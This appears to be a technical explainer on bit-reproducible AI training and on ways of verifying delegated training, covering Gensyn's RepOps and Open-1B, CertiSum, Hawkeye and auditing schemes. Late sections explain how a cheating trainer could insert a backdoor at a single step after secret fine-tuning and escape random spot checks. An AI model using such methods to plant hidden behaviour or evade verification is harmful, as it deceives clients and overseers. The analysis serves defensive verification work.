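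Donaghy and colleagues give no results for individual devices. The hash comparisons they describe come from restarts, when the cluster repeated earlier steps on the same type of GPU. These comparisons show that the computation is deterministic, but not that an Apple GPU would produce the same results as an H100. In their comparison of earlier systems, Rhyner and colleagues credit Open-1B with identical results across hardware, but they note that nobody has reported a replay on a different number of GPUs. Anyone with a supported machine can test the claim by repeating a step. Explaining a mismatch would be harder because outsiders can't read RepOps's proprietary source code.

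Gensyn's inference software also uses RepOps, and its documentation is the best source on current hardware support. According to Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, results are identical on any supported hardware, but the page does not list GPU models. The installation instructions in Gensyn's *Welcome* specify NVIDIA driver 570.00 or later on Linux, or 572.16 or later on Windows, and include a mode that needs no GPU.

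An undated copy of *repops-demo*, Gensyn's demonstration of the library, lists x86 and ARM processors and eleven NVIDIA GPUs, from the T4 and V100 to the H200, as supported. It requires an older driver than the current software does, so it probably describes an earlier version of the library. It also limits support to GPUs with a "compute capability", NVIDIA's number for each GPU generation's features, of 7.5 to 9. That limit excludes the V100, whose number is 7.0, even though the V100 is on the list. It would also exclude NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. A client who wants to use V100 or Blackwell GPUs should test them first.

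A trainer with AMD GPUs has no documented way to run RepOps on them. A machine with an AMD CPU can take part because it is x86, but without a GPU it would be far too slow to train a large model. It could still serve as the referee.

Support for Apple hardware is recent and may be incomplete. Gensyn writes that in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 of the inference software, more operators on Apple's chips match the processor's results byte for byte. Some evidently did not match before, and Gensyn doesn't say whether all of them do now. Version 0.8.0 also changed the default format on these chips from float16 to bfloat16, which is also 16-bit but has a wider range and less precision, because nearly every operation can then stay on the GPU. Since a default can depend on the machine, a client should state the format in the job description.

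Version 0.7.0 introduced an experimental feature that converts a Qwen model to a smaller number format and runs it reproducibly, but only on the H100. Until a different type of GPU can run it, nobody can compare its results across hardware, and a client who wanted a referee for it would need another H100.

Matching inference receipts are also limited evidence that two machines will agree in training. A receipt hashes only the tokens a model produced, and a small rounding difference usually leaves them all unchanged. Rhyner and colleagues gave a model 32 questions one at a time and then in batches of four, which can change how the GPU adds up numbers. With PyTorch's deterministic 16-bit arithmetic, 29 of the 32 answers stayed the same for all 64 tokens. A training hash covers every bit of the weights and the optimizer's stored values, so two machines could agree on many receipts and still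 disagree after one training step.

### The least capable device sets the rules

To get the same results on different machines, Donaghy and colleagues use only features that every supported device has. For example, Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same on every device.

The rule is necessary even when the discarded numbers have no effect on the network. Suppose a weight's gradient in Open-1B is 10⁻²⁰. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient, and the square, 10⁻⁴⁰, is subnormal. Open-1B's settings add 5% of the new square to the average, so if the average starts at zero, a machine that keeps subnormals stores about 5 × 10⁻⁴², while an Apple GPU stores 0. To compute the update, Adam adds 10⁻⁸ to the square root of the average. The root is at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is too small to change the sum, so both machines get the same weight. But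 the training state includes the average, so their hashes differ, and two honest trainers end up in a dispute.

Replacing such numbers with zero does little harm, but other restrictions can slow the faster machines or rule out useful methods. Metal, Apple's programming language for GPUs, has no 64-bit floating-point numbers, so a kernel that needs them can't run unchanged on an Apple GPU. Open-1B avoids this problem by using 64-bit integers in its attention gradients.

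The rule also makes it hard to add a device later. If the new device lacks a feature the others have, the developers must change the operators on every machine, and earlier hashes may no longer match. A client who will use only data-center GPUs gains nothing from restrictions meant for laptops, and may do better with a library for one type of hardware.

### Why tensor cores are harder

Ordinary training does most of its arithmetic on tensor cores, and a library can't fully control the order of addition inside them. *Hawkeye* describes a single instruction as multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and adding the result to a running total, so each entry is the sum of 16 products and the previous total. The programmer can fix the order of the instructions, but the circuit determines how it groups those 17 numbers, how many digits it keeps and when it rounds. NVIDIA documents only part of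 this behavior.

*Hawkeye* gives an example with four products:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S, another NVIDIA GPU, returns 0. A plain loop in 32-bit arithmetic would return 0.001. Near 65,504 the format can hold only multiples of about 0.004, so the first 0.001 is lost, the two large numbers cancel, and the second 0.001 remains. The L40S result is consistent with a circuit that lines up all four products with the largest and cuts off the digits that don't fit before adding.

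*Hawkeye* also reports that Lovelace, the L40S's generation, has the same accumulation structure as Ampere, the A100's generation. The grouping may therefore not fully explain the difference.

Two GPUs can also comply with the same standard and return different bits. Rhyner and colleagues explain that the specification for MXFP4, the 4-bit format in their experiments, defines how to encode numbers and what the product of two blocks means mathematically, but lets each vendor choose the precision, rounding and order of the additions. Such differences have a larger effect at lower precision. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in 16-bit arithmetic.

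Integer sums avoid the problem because they need no rounding, as long as they don't overflow. Open-1B's longest 8-bit sums add 16,384 products, one for each token of a micro-batch, and a 32-bit integer can always hold the sum of about eight times as many. A CPU, or a GPU without 8-bit tensor cores, can compute the same sum with its integer circuits.

The effect of an overflow depends on the hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* points out that if integers wrap around to the negative end of their range, the result is wrong but still the same in every order. Some instructions instead cap the result at the largest value. With a limit of 100, such an instruction computes (60 + 60) − 60 as 40, but 60 + (60 − 60) as 60.

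Even without overflow, using integers guarantees reproducible results only for the sum. Converting the inputs to 8 bits and scaling the result back both use floating-point numbers, so these operations still need fixed rules. Open-1B's output layer and attention scores also use floating point.

### Other ways to get identical bits

Researchers have tried four other approaches, which differ in the hardware they allow and in how much work they leave to the trainer.

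| Method | Published test | Trainer's overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the rounding | Training ResNet-50 and GPT-2 on three NVIDIA GPU models | 20% to 40% for GPT-2 |
| Checking that sums are exact | Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% over ordinary MXFP4, at larger input sizes |
| Imitating the GPU | Matrix products from three NVIDIA generations, repeated on a processor | None |
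| Using integers throughout | Inference on ARM and x86 processors | No comparison with ordinary floating point |

### Recording the rounding

In the method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, the trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds intermediate results to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two GPUs differ only in their last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

Suppose the target format has three digits. If one GPU gets 1.23210 and another gets 1.23212, both round to 1.23. But if they get 1.23499 and 1.23501, one rounds to 1.23 and the other to 1.24. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

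This works for one trainer and an auditor who repeats the job later. It fits refereed delegation less well, because the trainers work independently. At 1.235, one honest trainer might round down and the other up, and their states would differ from then on. To prevent this, one trainer would have to follow the other's log throughout the run. A dishonest trainer also gains a little freedom from the log, since the auditor has to accept rounding in either direction near a boundary.

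Arun and colleagues argue that RepOps can make up for its higher overhead by using low precision. Open-1B only partly supports this, since the run was still several times slower than compiled PyTorch. A stronger objection is that the method needs 64-bit numbers, which restricts the hardware. Apple's GPUs don't support them, and most consumer NVIDIA GPUs process them at a small fraction of their 32-bit speed. The method's logs also need far more storage than hashes do.

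### Checking that a sum is exact

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the tensor cores and checks whether they could have rounded anything. Take one row from each of two MXFP4 matrices, with blocks of two numbers instead of the usual 32:

- *x* = (1.5, −2, 12, 2), with scales of 1 and 4 for the two blocks
- *y* = (2, 1, −12, 2), with scales of 1 and 2

The finest step in this format is half the scale, so all these numbers are whole multiples of 0.5. In units of 0.5, the rows are (3, −4, 24, 4) and (4, 2, −24, 4). Their products are 12, −8, −576 and 16, and the absolute values add up to

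12 + 8 + 576 + 16 = 612.

Since 612 is far below CertiSum's limit of 2²⁴ (16,777,216), the additions are exact in any order. Every machine computes −556, which becomes −139 after multiplying by the combined unit of 0.25.

The method works best when the blocks in a row have similar scales. If only the second block of each row had a scale 256 times as large, the third product would become −37,748,736, which is over the limit. If every scale were 256 times as large, the units would grow too and the integers would stay the same, so large numbers alone don't make the check fail.

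Adding up the absolute products for every entry would take as much work as the matrix multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records three values for each row while converting it to 4 bits: the sum of the absolute values, the largest absolute value and the sum of the squares. These are 35, 24 and 617 for *x*, and 34, 24 and 612 for *y*. The total of the absolute products can't exceed any of the following:

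- 35 × 24 = 840
- 24 × 34 = 816
- √(617 × 612) ≈ 614.5

The first bound, 614.5, is below 2²⁴, so CertiSum accepts the result without examining the individual products. This check takes the same time for a row of four numbers as for a row of four thousand. If the bound is too high, CertiSum tries two tighter ones that take more work. If those are also too high, it recomputes the entry exactly, for instance by splitting the sum into parts that pass the check and merging them without rounding.

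The result is the exact sum, rounded once, so it doesn't depend on any GPU's design. A referee could compute a disputed entry on an ordinary processor with large integers. Trainers could also use different numbers of GPUs. Every 40 steps, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of AMD GPUs and how the GPUs shared the work, and the run still matched a single-GPU run bit for bit. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the losses began to differ at the first step after the first change.

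CertiSum is also fast at larger input sizes, where it took between 0.81 and 1.00 times as long as the faster of two ordinary 16-bit implementations. RepOps was several times slower than ordinary 16-bit training in the Open-1B benchmarks, but the comparison isn't direct because CertiSum gains speed from using 4-bit numbers on newer GPUs. At smaller sizes, CertiSum's overhead over ordinary MXFP4 rose to between 15.4% and 77.3%. Its training steps also took 16% to 22% longer on code than on web text, mainly because more entries needed checking and recomputing.

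Trainers need GPUs with MXFP4 circuits, such as AMD's MI350X or NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which excludes the A100 and H100. Rhyner and colleagues measured speed only on the MI350X, and 200 steps are too few to show how a model turns out after a full run in this format. CertiSum covers matrix products, attention and the sums across GPUs. All other operators, such as normalization, must already give the same bits on every machine, so a client would still need something like RepOps for those.

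### Imitating the GPU

*Hawkeye* (March 2026) leaves the trainer's software unchanged. An auditor repeats the matrix products on a CPU, using a program that imitates the tensor cores of the trainer's GPU.

To write this program, its developers had to find out how each type of tensor core adds. As Yang and colleagues did with cuBLAS, they used large values that cancel out and tiny ones that may get lost. They placed the large values in every possible combination of the 16 products, which revealed the order of the whole sum. Further tests showed how many digits the circuit keeps and how it rounds.

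The developers tested the program on NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace GPUs with two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. It reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix products bit for bit.

This would give the client more choice of referee but not of trainers. A processor could check a product from an H100 without slowing the trainers. But a trainer with an A100 would still get different bits from one with an H100, unless it imitated the H100 in software for the whole run, which would be far too slow. The client would therefore still need two independent providers with the same type of GPU.

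*Hawkeye* also covers only matrix multiplication, so the referee would need matching versions of every other operator. The referee must also know how the trainer's library divides long sums. Yang and colleagues found that in cuBLAS this can change with the GPU and the shape of the matrix. Each new generation of tensor cores will need its own tests.

### Using integers throughout

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* presents tritify, a program that runs trained models without any floating-point arithmetic. It converts the weights once, to integers of about 19 bits each, and converts the values passed between operators as the model runs. It replaces functions such as the exponential with tables of precomputed integers. Two programs that use only integers can still round or overflow differently when they scale a value, so tritify also fixes the width of every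 integer, the rounding rule and the order of the operations.

An Apple M3 Max and an AMD EPYC processor produced identical output scores when running a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a text of 512 tokens. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion parameters, produced the same bits when run across three machines as on one. The evidence for GPUs is limited, since the only published match is for one matrix product on an Apple GPU.

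The integer model differs slightly from the floating-point original, agreeing on the most likely next token at 509 of the 512 positions. The difference wouldn't matter to a referee, because the client can define the integer version as the correct one. Speed would be a bigger obstacle, because even with parallel processing, the small Qwen model needed 11.4 seconds for the 512 tokens.

tritify doesn't train models, and training in integers is harder because a few gradients are much larger than the rest. If the largest value sets the scale, most of the others have only a few integer steps left to distinguish them. Donaghy and colleagues met this problem in Open-1B's 8-bit backward pass. They spread the large values out with a mathematical rotation before converting the numbers, which reduced the relative error of the weight gradients from about 5% to about 1%. They still kept the optimizer in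 floating point.

### When an update changes the bits

Two machines that agree today can disagree after an ordinary software update. Gensyn's *Troubleshooting* lists the changes that can make receipts from earlier versions of the company's inference software fail under version 0.8.0:

| Update | Change that can make an old receipt fail |
|---|---|
| 0.5.0 to 0.6.0 | Different output bits from one normalization kernel |
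| 0.6.0 to 0.7.0 | Different tokens for the same text in some models; different handling of −0 and subnormal inputs in some kernels |
| 0.7.0 to 0.8.0 | Different attention results on NVIDIA GPUs when generating text with more than 256 tokens of context; different results from some 8-bit matrix products on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs if scaling back overflows |

A provider whose receipt fails for one of these reasons ran the right model on the right prompt, but the person checking the receipt used software that computes something slightly different.

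The attention change in version 0.8.0 probably came from an effort to make the software faster. The same release introduced an attention kernel that splits long sums into parts, which regroups the additions. RepOps needs many such improvements to match the speed of ordinary libraries, and any that regroups a sum can make the new version's results differ from the old one's.

The tokens changed because of a software upgrade, not because of arithmetic. Gensyn upgraded Transformers, the library that divides text into tokens, and the new version divides some prompts differently for models such as OLMo-1B. The client therefore has to fix the version of all the software that handles the data, as well as the version of the operator library.

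A difference between library versions can go unnoticed for weeks of training. Suppose trainer A and the referee use version 0.8.0 of an operator library, trainer B uses 0.7.0, and the two versions give different results only when scaling an 8-bit product back causes an overflow. If the first overflow happens at step 40,000, comparing hashes early in the run won't reveal the difference, and the referee will later rule against B as if it had tampered with that product.

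A container, which packages a program with the other software it needs, can easily prevent most version differences. Gensyn's container for version 0.8.0 includes fixed versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers and the operating system's libraries. The client can identify the container in the job description by its hash, which is safer than using a version number because a publisher can replace the file without changing the version number.

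A container doesn't include the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine and can change a kernel's output bits, as Yang and colleagues warned. Gensyn's instructions set only a minimum driver version. Developers can reduce the risk of mismatched outputs by shipping kernels precompiled for each GPU model. On a Mac, the driver and the GPU compiler come with the operating system, so a routine system update replaces both. The client should therefore also specify the permitted driver or system versions, and trainers should turn off automatic updates until the job ends.

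Gensyn's receipts record the software version and the device, but according to Gensyn's description of the format, the final hash covers neither. Someone could change the version number in an honest receipt, and it would still pass the quick check that its hashes are consistent. The receipt might then fail when another person reran the model with the wrong version. A training commitment can avoid this if its hash covers the job description, including the software versions.

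For old receipts, Gensyn recommends using the software version that produced them. A client who may need to settle a training dispute months later should do the same, and keep a copy of the container, a suitable driver and a machine that can run both. Some of Gensyn's software is proprietary and comes from the company's own servers, so the client can't count on being able to download an old version later.

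## Checking a real run and reading the result

Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first fully auditable open-source language model, meaning anyone can repeat any step of its training and compare the result bit for bit. The model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100s rented from Google.

Gensyn was the only trainer of Open-1B, so the run did not use refereed delegation. The company published a hash for every step so that others could check the work afterwards. The run therefore tested reproducible operators and commitments at a large scale, but it did not test the dispute game.

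### The run and the model

The training data came from four public collections: general web pages (67% of tokens), educational web pages (13%), computer code (12%), and scientific and mathematical text (8%). Together they hold 450 billion tokens in 332 million documents. The run ended before using them all, so it never repeated a document, but Gensyn did not remove near-copies that appear in both web collections. The loss on text kept out of training fell from 6.59 to 2.58, reaching 2.70 after a quarter of the run.

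The run had seven segments, so the team could compare hashes at six restarts. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. If every restart went back less than that, the comparisons covered fewer than 600 steps, or less than 1% of the run.

Donaghy and colleagues compare the finished model with OLMo 2 1B after its main training phase. The last column gives the approximate score from guessing.

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B | Guessing |
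|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 48.6 | 67.5 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 54.1 | 67.8 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.2 | 26.1 | 25 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.9 | 26.9 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 11.7 | 11.1 | 10 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 30.0 | 50.1 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Average of ten tests, including three not shown | 25.4 | 31.9 | |

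Neither model does much better than guessing on the two exam tests. The gap between the models is widest in general knowledge, where more training data helps, and OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. Open-1B's lead on ARC-Challenge may be an artifact, because Donaghy and colleagues tried two ways of posing such questions and kept the better score, while most of the OLMo figures come from that model's own paper. Donaghy and colleagues used the same program to evaluate both models on a separate set of ten tests, where Open-1B averaged 50.1 and OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.5.

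### Checking a step

Gensyn released the final weights, training data, training and evaluation code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. It also released an audit program that does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device and adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster.

To check step 30,001, an auditor downloads the checkpoint from step 30,000, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. The audit program then uses the seed to work out which examples belong to the step, runs the step and hashes the new state. If this hash matches the published one for step 30,001, Gensyn carried out the step as declared.

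Checking step 30,050 takes more work because Gensyn did not publish the state just before it. Donaghy and colleagues don't explain how an auditor should obtain that state, but the obvious way is to repeat the 50 steps from step 30,000. The auditor can compare each of those steps with its own published hash. The practical unit of an audit is therefore an interval of 100 steps. Publishing the state after every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes instead of 13 terabytes.

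The audit of the first interval starts from the initial weights, which anyone can compute from the seed. Each later audit starts from the state that the previous one confirmed. If nobody checks one of the intervals, the trainer could have replaced the weights there, and all the later steps would still match.

### How long an audit takes

On one node, eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, or about 5,260 tokens per GPU. A step in the main phase has 4,718,592 tokens, so one H100 would need about 897 seconds, or 15 minutes. The batch size changed twice during the run, which gives these estimates:

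| Part of the run | Steps | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | 1,272 | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Main phase | 75,446 | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Last 40 billion tokens | 4,239 | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

One H100 would need about 880 days to repeat the whole run. If 810 people each reran one interval on an H100, they could finish in just over two days. Donaghy and colleagues give no times for consumer hardware, but a device a tenth as fast as an H100 would need two and a half hours for a main-phase step and about ten days for an interval.

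Donaghy and colleagues link to an app for auditors, but they don't report how many steps people outside Gensyn have checked. That number matters a great deal because a hash only commits the trainer to a claim. A dishonest trainer could publish 80,957 hashes of invented states, and nobody would know until someone repeated a step. The final hash alone therefore doesn't prove how Gensyn trained the model, although the paper calls it conclusive proof.

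Because the correct hashes are public, an auditor could copy one and report a match without running anything. One remedy would be to ask two auditors of the same step for a hash that Gensyn has not published, such as the hash of an intermediate tensor. Each would commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

Gensyn is now training a larger auditable model, Open-8B, which it intends for practical use. If that model has 8 billion weights and stores its state in the same formats, a checkpoint will take up 80 gigabytes, equal to the entire memory of an H100. With the same batch size, a step would take one GPU more than an hour.

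### Three ways to check a training job

With two complete training runs and a referee, the client gets the result of the check before accepting the model, while a public audit like Open-1B's can start after people are already using the model.

Gensyn has also proposed a cheaper arrangement for paid jobs. One trainer does the whole job and commits to several checkpoints. A blockchain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second provider, the verifier, repeats only that interval. If the two disagree, they play the usual dispute game. A penalty far larger than the payment for the job is meant to deter the trainer from cheating. Gensyn gives no formula for the penalty and doesn't report using this arrangement.

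| Procedure | Training repeated | Chance of finding one altered step | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full runs with a referee | All | Certain | One of the two trainers |
| One run with random rechecks | A small share | About equal to that share | The verifier |
| Public audit | Whatever volunteers cover | Certain once they cover every step | At least one auditor of each step |

### What random rechecks find

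Suppose a run has *n* steps and the trainer altered *t* of them. A randomly chosen step is one of the altered steps with probability *t*/*n*, so a single check misses the cheating with probability 1 − *t*/*n*. If the verifier makes *m* independent checks, the chance that at least one of them finds an altered step is

1 − (1 − *t*/*n*)^*m*.

For a run of 80,957 steps, this gives:

| Altered steps | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
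|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 11.6% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 70.9% | over 99.9% |
| 810 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching a trainer that skips 1% of the work but very poor at catching one that alters a single step. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered step, the verifier has to check 95% of the run.

A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter very little. Donaghy and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. A main-phase step of Open-1B has room for about 3,500 documents of average length, so all the poisoned examples could fit into one step.

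A cheating trainer could insert the backdoor at a single step, even if one ordinary update might not be enough for the network to learn it. The trainer could secretly fine-tune a copy of the model for as long as it liked, swap in the altered weights at one step, and train honestly from there. Only that step would fail a check. A sudden jump in the weights might arouse suspicion, but a short fine-tuning run need not change them much.

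Widely spaced checkpoints make spot checks even less reliable. With a saved state only every 100 steps, checking 1,000 scattered steps would mean rerunning tens of thousands, because the verifier has to start each check from the last saved state. A verifier would sensibly check ten whole intervals instead, which also contain 1,000 steps but require no extra ones. But if a trainer put 100 altered steps into a single interval, the chance of catching them would fall from 70.9% with scattered checks to 1.2%.

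### How large a penalty has to be

Let *g* be what the trainer gains by cheating, *p* the chance of getting caught and *P* the penalty. If the trainer keeps the gain either way, cheating loses money on average when *pP* is larger than *g*, so the penalty has to satisfy

*P* > *g*/*p*.

Gensyn's proposal looks sound against a lazy trainer, which skips *t* of the *n* steps in a job. If the job costs *C* to compute, the trainer saves *C* × *t*/*n*. A single random check catches the trainer with probability *p* = *t*/*n*, so the condition becomes *P* > *C*. A penalty slightly above the cost of the job is therefore enough, however many steps the trainer skips.

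The value of a backdoor doesn't depend on how much computation the trainer saves. With one altered step and 1,000 checks, the penalty has to be 81 times the gain. If the backdoor were worth $1 million to the trainer, deterring it would take a penalty of more than $81 million, and few providers could put down such a deposit. Some attackers, such as intelligence agencies, might not care about the money. A client who worries about backdoors should pay for two complete runs or have auditors check every step.

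For random checks to work, the trainer must commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which interval the verifier will repeat. Otherwise it could cheat in the other intervals. It must also face a penalty if it withdraws after seeing the draw, or it could keep trying until the verifier drew an interval in which it hadn't cheated.

### What Gensyn has deployed

Gensyn writes that it uses Verde in Judge, its system for evaluating answers with AI models. Gensyn built Judge because most such evaluations rely on closed models, which their owners can change without notice. In the first demonstration, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appeared piece by piece, and early correct bets paid more than late ones. Judge then decided which answer was right.

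Judge's compiler labels every operation with the original graph node it came from. A single layer may become a transposition, a multiplication and an addition, and all three keep the layer's label. If two providers disagree on the multiplication, the referee can tell which part of the agreed graph it belongs to.

The models in that demonstration came from RL Swarm, a Gensyn project for training models over the internet. Gensyn has since archived RL Swarm, and the front page of its documentation lists the company's current developer tools without mentioning Judge.

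The best-documented tool on that page is the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), the inference software whose receipts and version changes came up earlier. Gensyn announced it on 17 March 2026, according to the company's home page, *machines that predict the future*. REE runs more than 40 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and there are two ways to check its receipts. Validation recomputes the hashes from the receipt's contents, so someone could make up an answer, hash it correctly and pass. Verification runs the model again and compares the output, which would expose the made-up answer.

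Ortega, Decker and Boneville write in *Introducing REE* that "a receipt is not a lie detector." It doesn't show that the prompt was true, that the model gave a good answer, or that any outside tools the model used, such as a web search, returned accurate data.

One person verifies a receipt by rerunning the whole computation, again without a referee or dispute game. This is practical because generating a single answer takes far less work than training. Gensyn suggests a faster check for the future, in which the verifier uses the finished text to compute the model's predictions for every position in one pass, instead of generating the text one token at a time.

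Both Judge and REE run models that are already trained. Neither Gensyn's description of Verde in production nor Donaghy and colleagues' paper mentions a training dispute between independent parties. There has therefore been no public test of the deadlines, deposits and reruns in a real training dispute.

### Reading a match

If a check succeeds, the next thing to establish is how much it covered. These questions help:

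- What did the hash include? A match on generated tokens, as in a receipt from REE, is weaker evidence than a match on the whole training state.
- Which steps did someone repeat, and do they form an unbroken chain from the initial weights to the final ones?
- Who repeated them, and do they have ties to the trainer?
- Is the model now in use the one from the last audited step? A company could fine-tune it afterwards, or serve a different one.
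- Did the trainer publish the full job description before the run? If not, it may have tried several seeds or data orders and published the run it liked best.

If all of these questions have good answers, a match shows that the trainer followed the declared recipe, but not that the recipe was good. The low benchmark scores illustrate this, as does the attention fault in an early run of Open-1B, which every machine would have reproduced.

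The data are a bigger concern. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, which is true if the audit covers the altered steps. But if an attacker had placed poisoned pages on the public web, and one of the four collections had included them, Open-1B would have been trained on them and every hash would still match. Nobody can rule this out by reading all the documents, which would take ten and a half years at one document a second, nonstop.

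Publishing the data still helps if researchers later discover that a page was poisoned, because they can search the data for it and use the seed to work out at which step the model saw it. Outsiders can't do this with most models.

### Reading a mismatch

A mismatch can come from fraud, a hardware fault or a difference in software, and the last two are easier to rule out first. An auditor can work through the possibilities in this order:

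1. Hash the starting checkpoint and the data files again, in case a download went wrong.
2. Compare the software with the job description, including the container's hash and the driver version.
3. Repeat the step on the same machine. If the two attempts give different hashes, the fault probably lies with that machine.
4. Have someone else repeat the step on another type of hardware. If the mismatch appears on only one type, an operator may be faulty there.

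If several independent setups agree with one another but not with the trainer, the trainer did not follow the recipe at that step. This doesn't prove fraud. Suppose a memory error changes one weight on one of the trainer's GPUs just before the software hashes the state. The trainer publishes the hash of the damaged state and continues training from it without noticing. When it later repeats the step, it gets the auditors' hash instead of the one it published.

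The size and pattern of the difference can help an auditor tell a memory error from a deliberate change. With Open-1B, an auditor could continue training to the next published checkpoint and compare the resulting numbers with Gensyn's. But small errors spread through training, so after dozens of steps the two causes may look alike. They would be easier to tell apart if the trainer had kept the state from directly after the disputed step.

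Srivastava and colleagues write that a client whose auditor reports a mismatch can reject the model, take legal action against the trainer, ask for another audit, or dispute the auditor's evidence if it looks wrong. The last option is necessary because auditors can cheat too. For example, a competitor could report a false mismatch to damage the trainer's reputation.

### Operator code that outsiders can't read

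Every comparison so far has assumed that the operator library, RepOps, does what its maker describes. RepOps is proprietary, and auditors of Open-1B have to run it to get matching hashes. If it contained a mistake or a hidden function, trainers, auditors and referees would all reproduce the same wrong result. A match therefore shows only that RepOps produces this model from the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues claim slightly more when they write that anyone can verify every operation.

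Outsiders can test an operator without seeing its source code by feeding it many different inputs and comparing its outputs with results computed at high precision. This would catch most ordinary mistakes, but probably not a function designed to respond only to one rare input.

A stronger safeguard would be a second library, written by people outside Gensyn, that returns the same bits. They would need an exact specification of every operator, including the order in which it adds numbers and where it rounds. Gensyn says Judge's compiler already checks each operator against a written specification, so publishing such specifications for RepOps might be manageable. RepDL shows that an open library of this kind is possible, at least on a smaller scale.

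### Finding an honest trainer

Refereed delegation also fails if every trainer is dishonest, and paying more trainers doesn't help if one party controls them all. Two providers with different names may belong to one owner or rent machines from the same data center. An attacker who broke into both providers could make them return the same false result, so no dispute would arise.

A client can lower this risk by choosing providers with different owners in different countries and not telling either who the other is. Reproducible operators make this easier because the providers don't need to use the same cloud company or type of GPU. The client can also pay each trainer for exposing the other, which gives two separate companies that agreed to cheat a financial reason to break the agreement but has no effect on two trainers with the same owner.

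Publishing the hashes and checkpoints, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, gives the client another chance to detect cheating. Even if all the original trainers colluded, an honest outsider could repeat the altered step years later and find the mismatch. The outsider would need the old software and a machine that can still run it, and would have to pick the interval containing that step out of 810.
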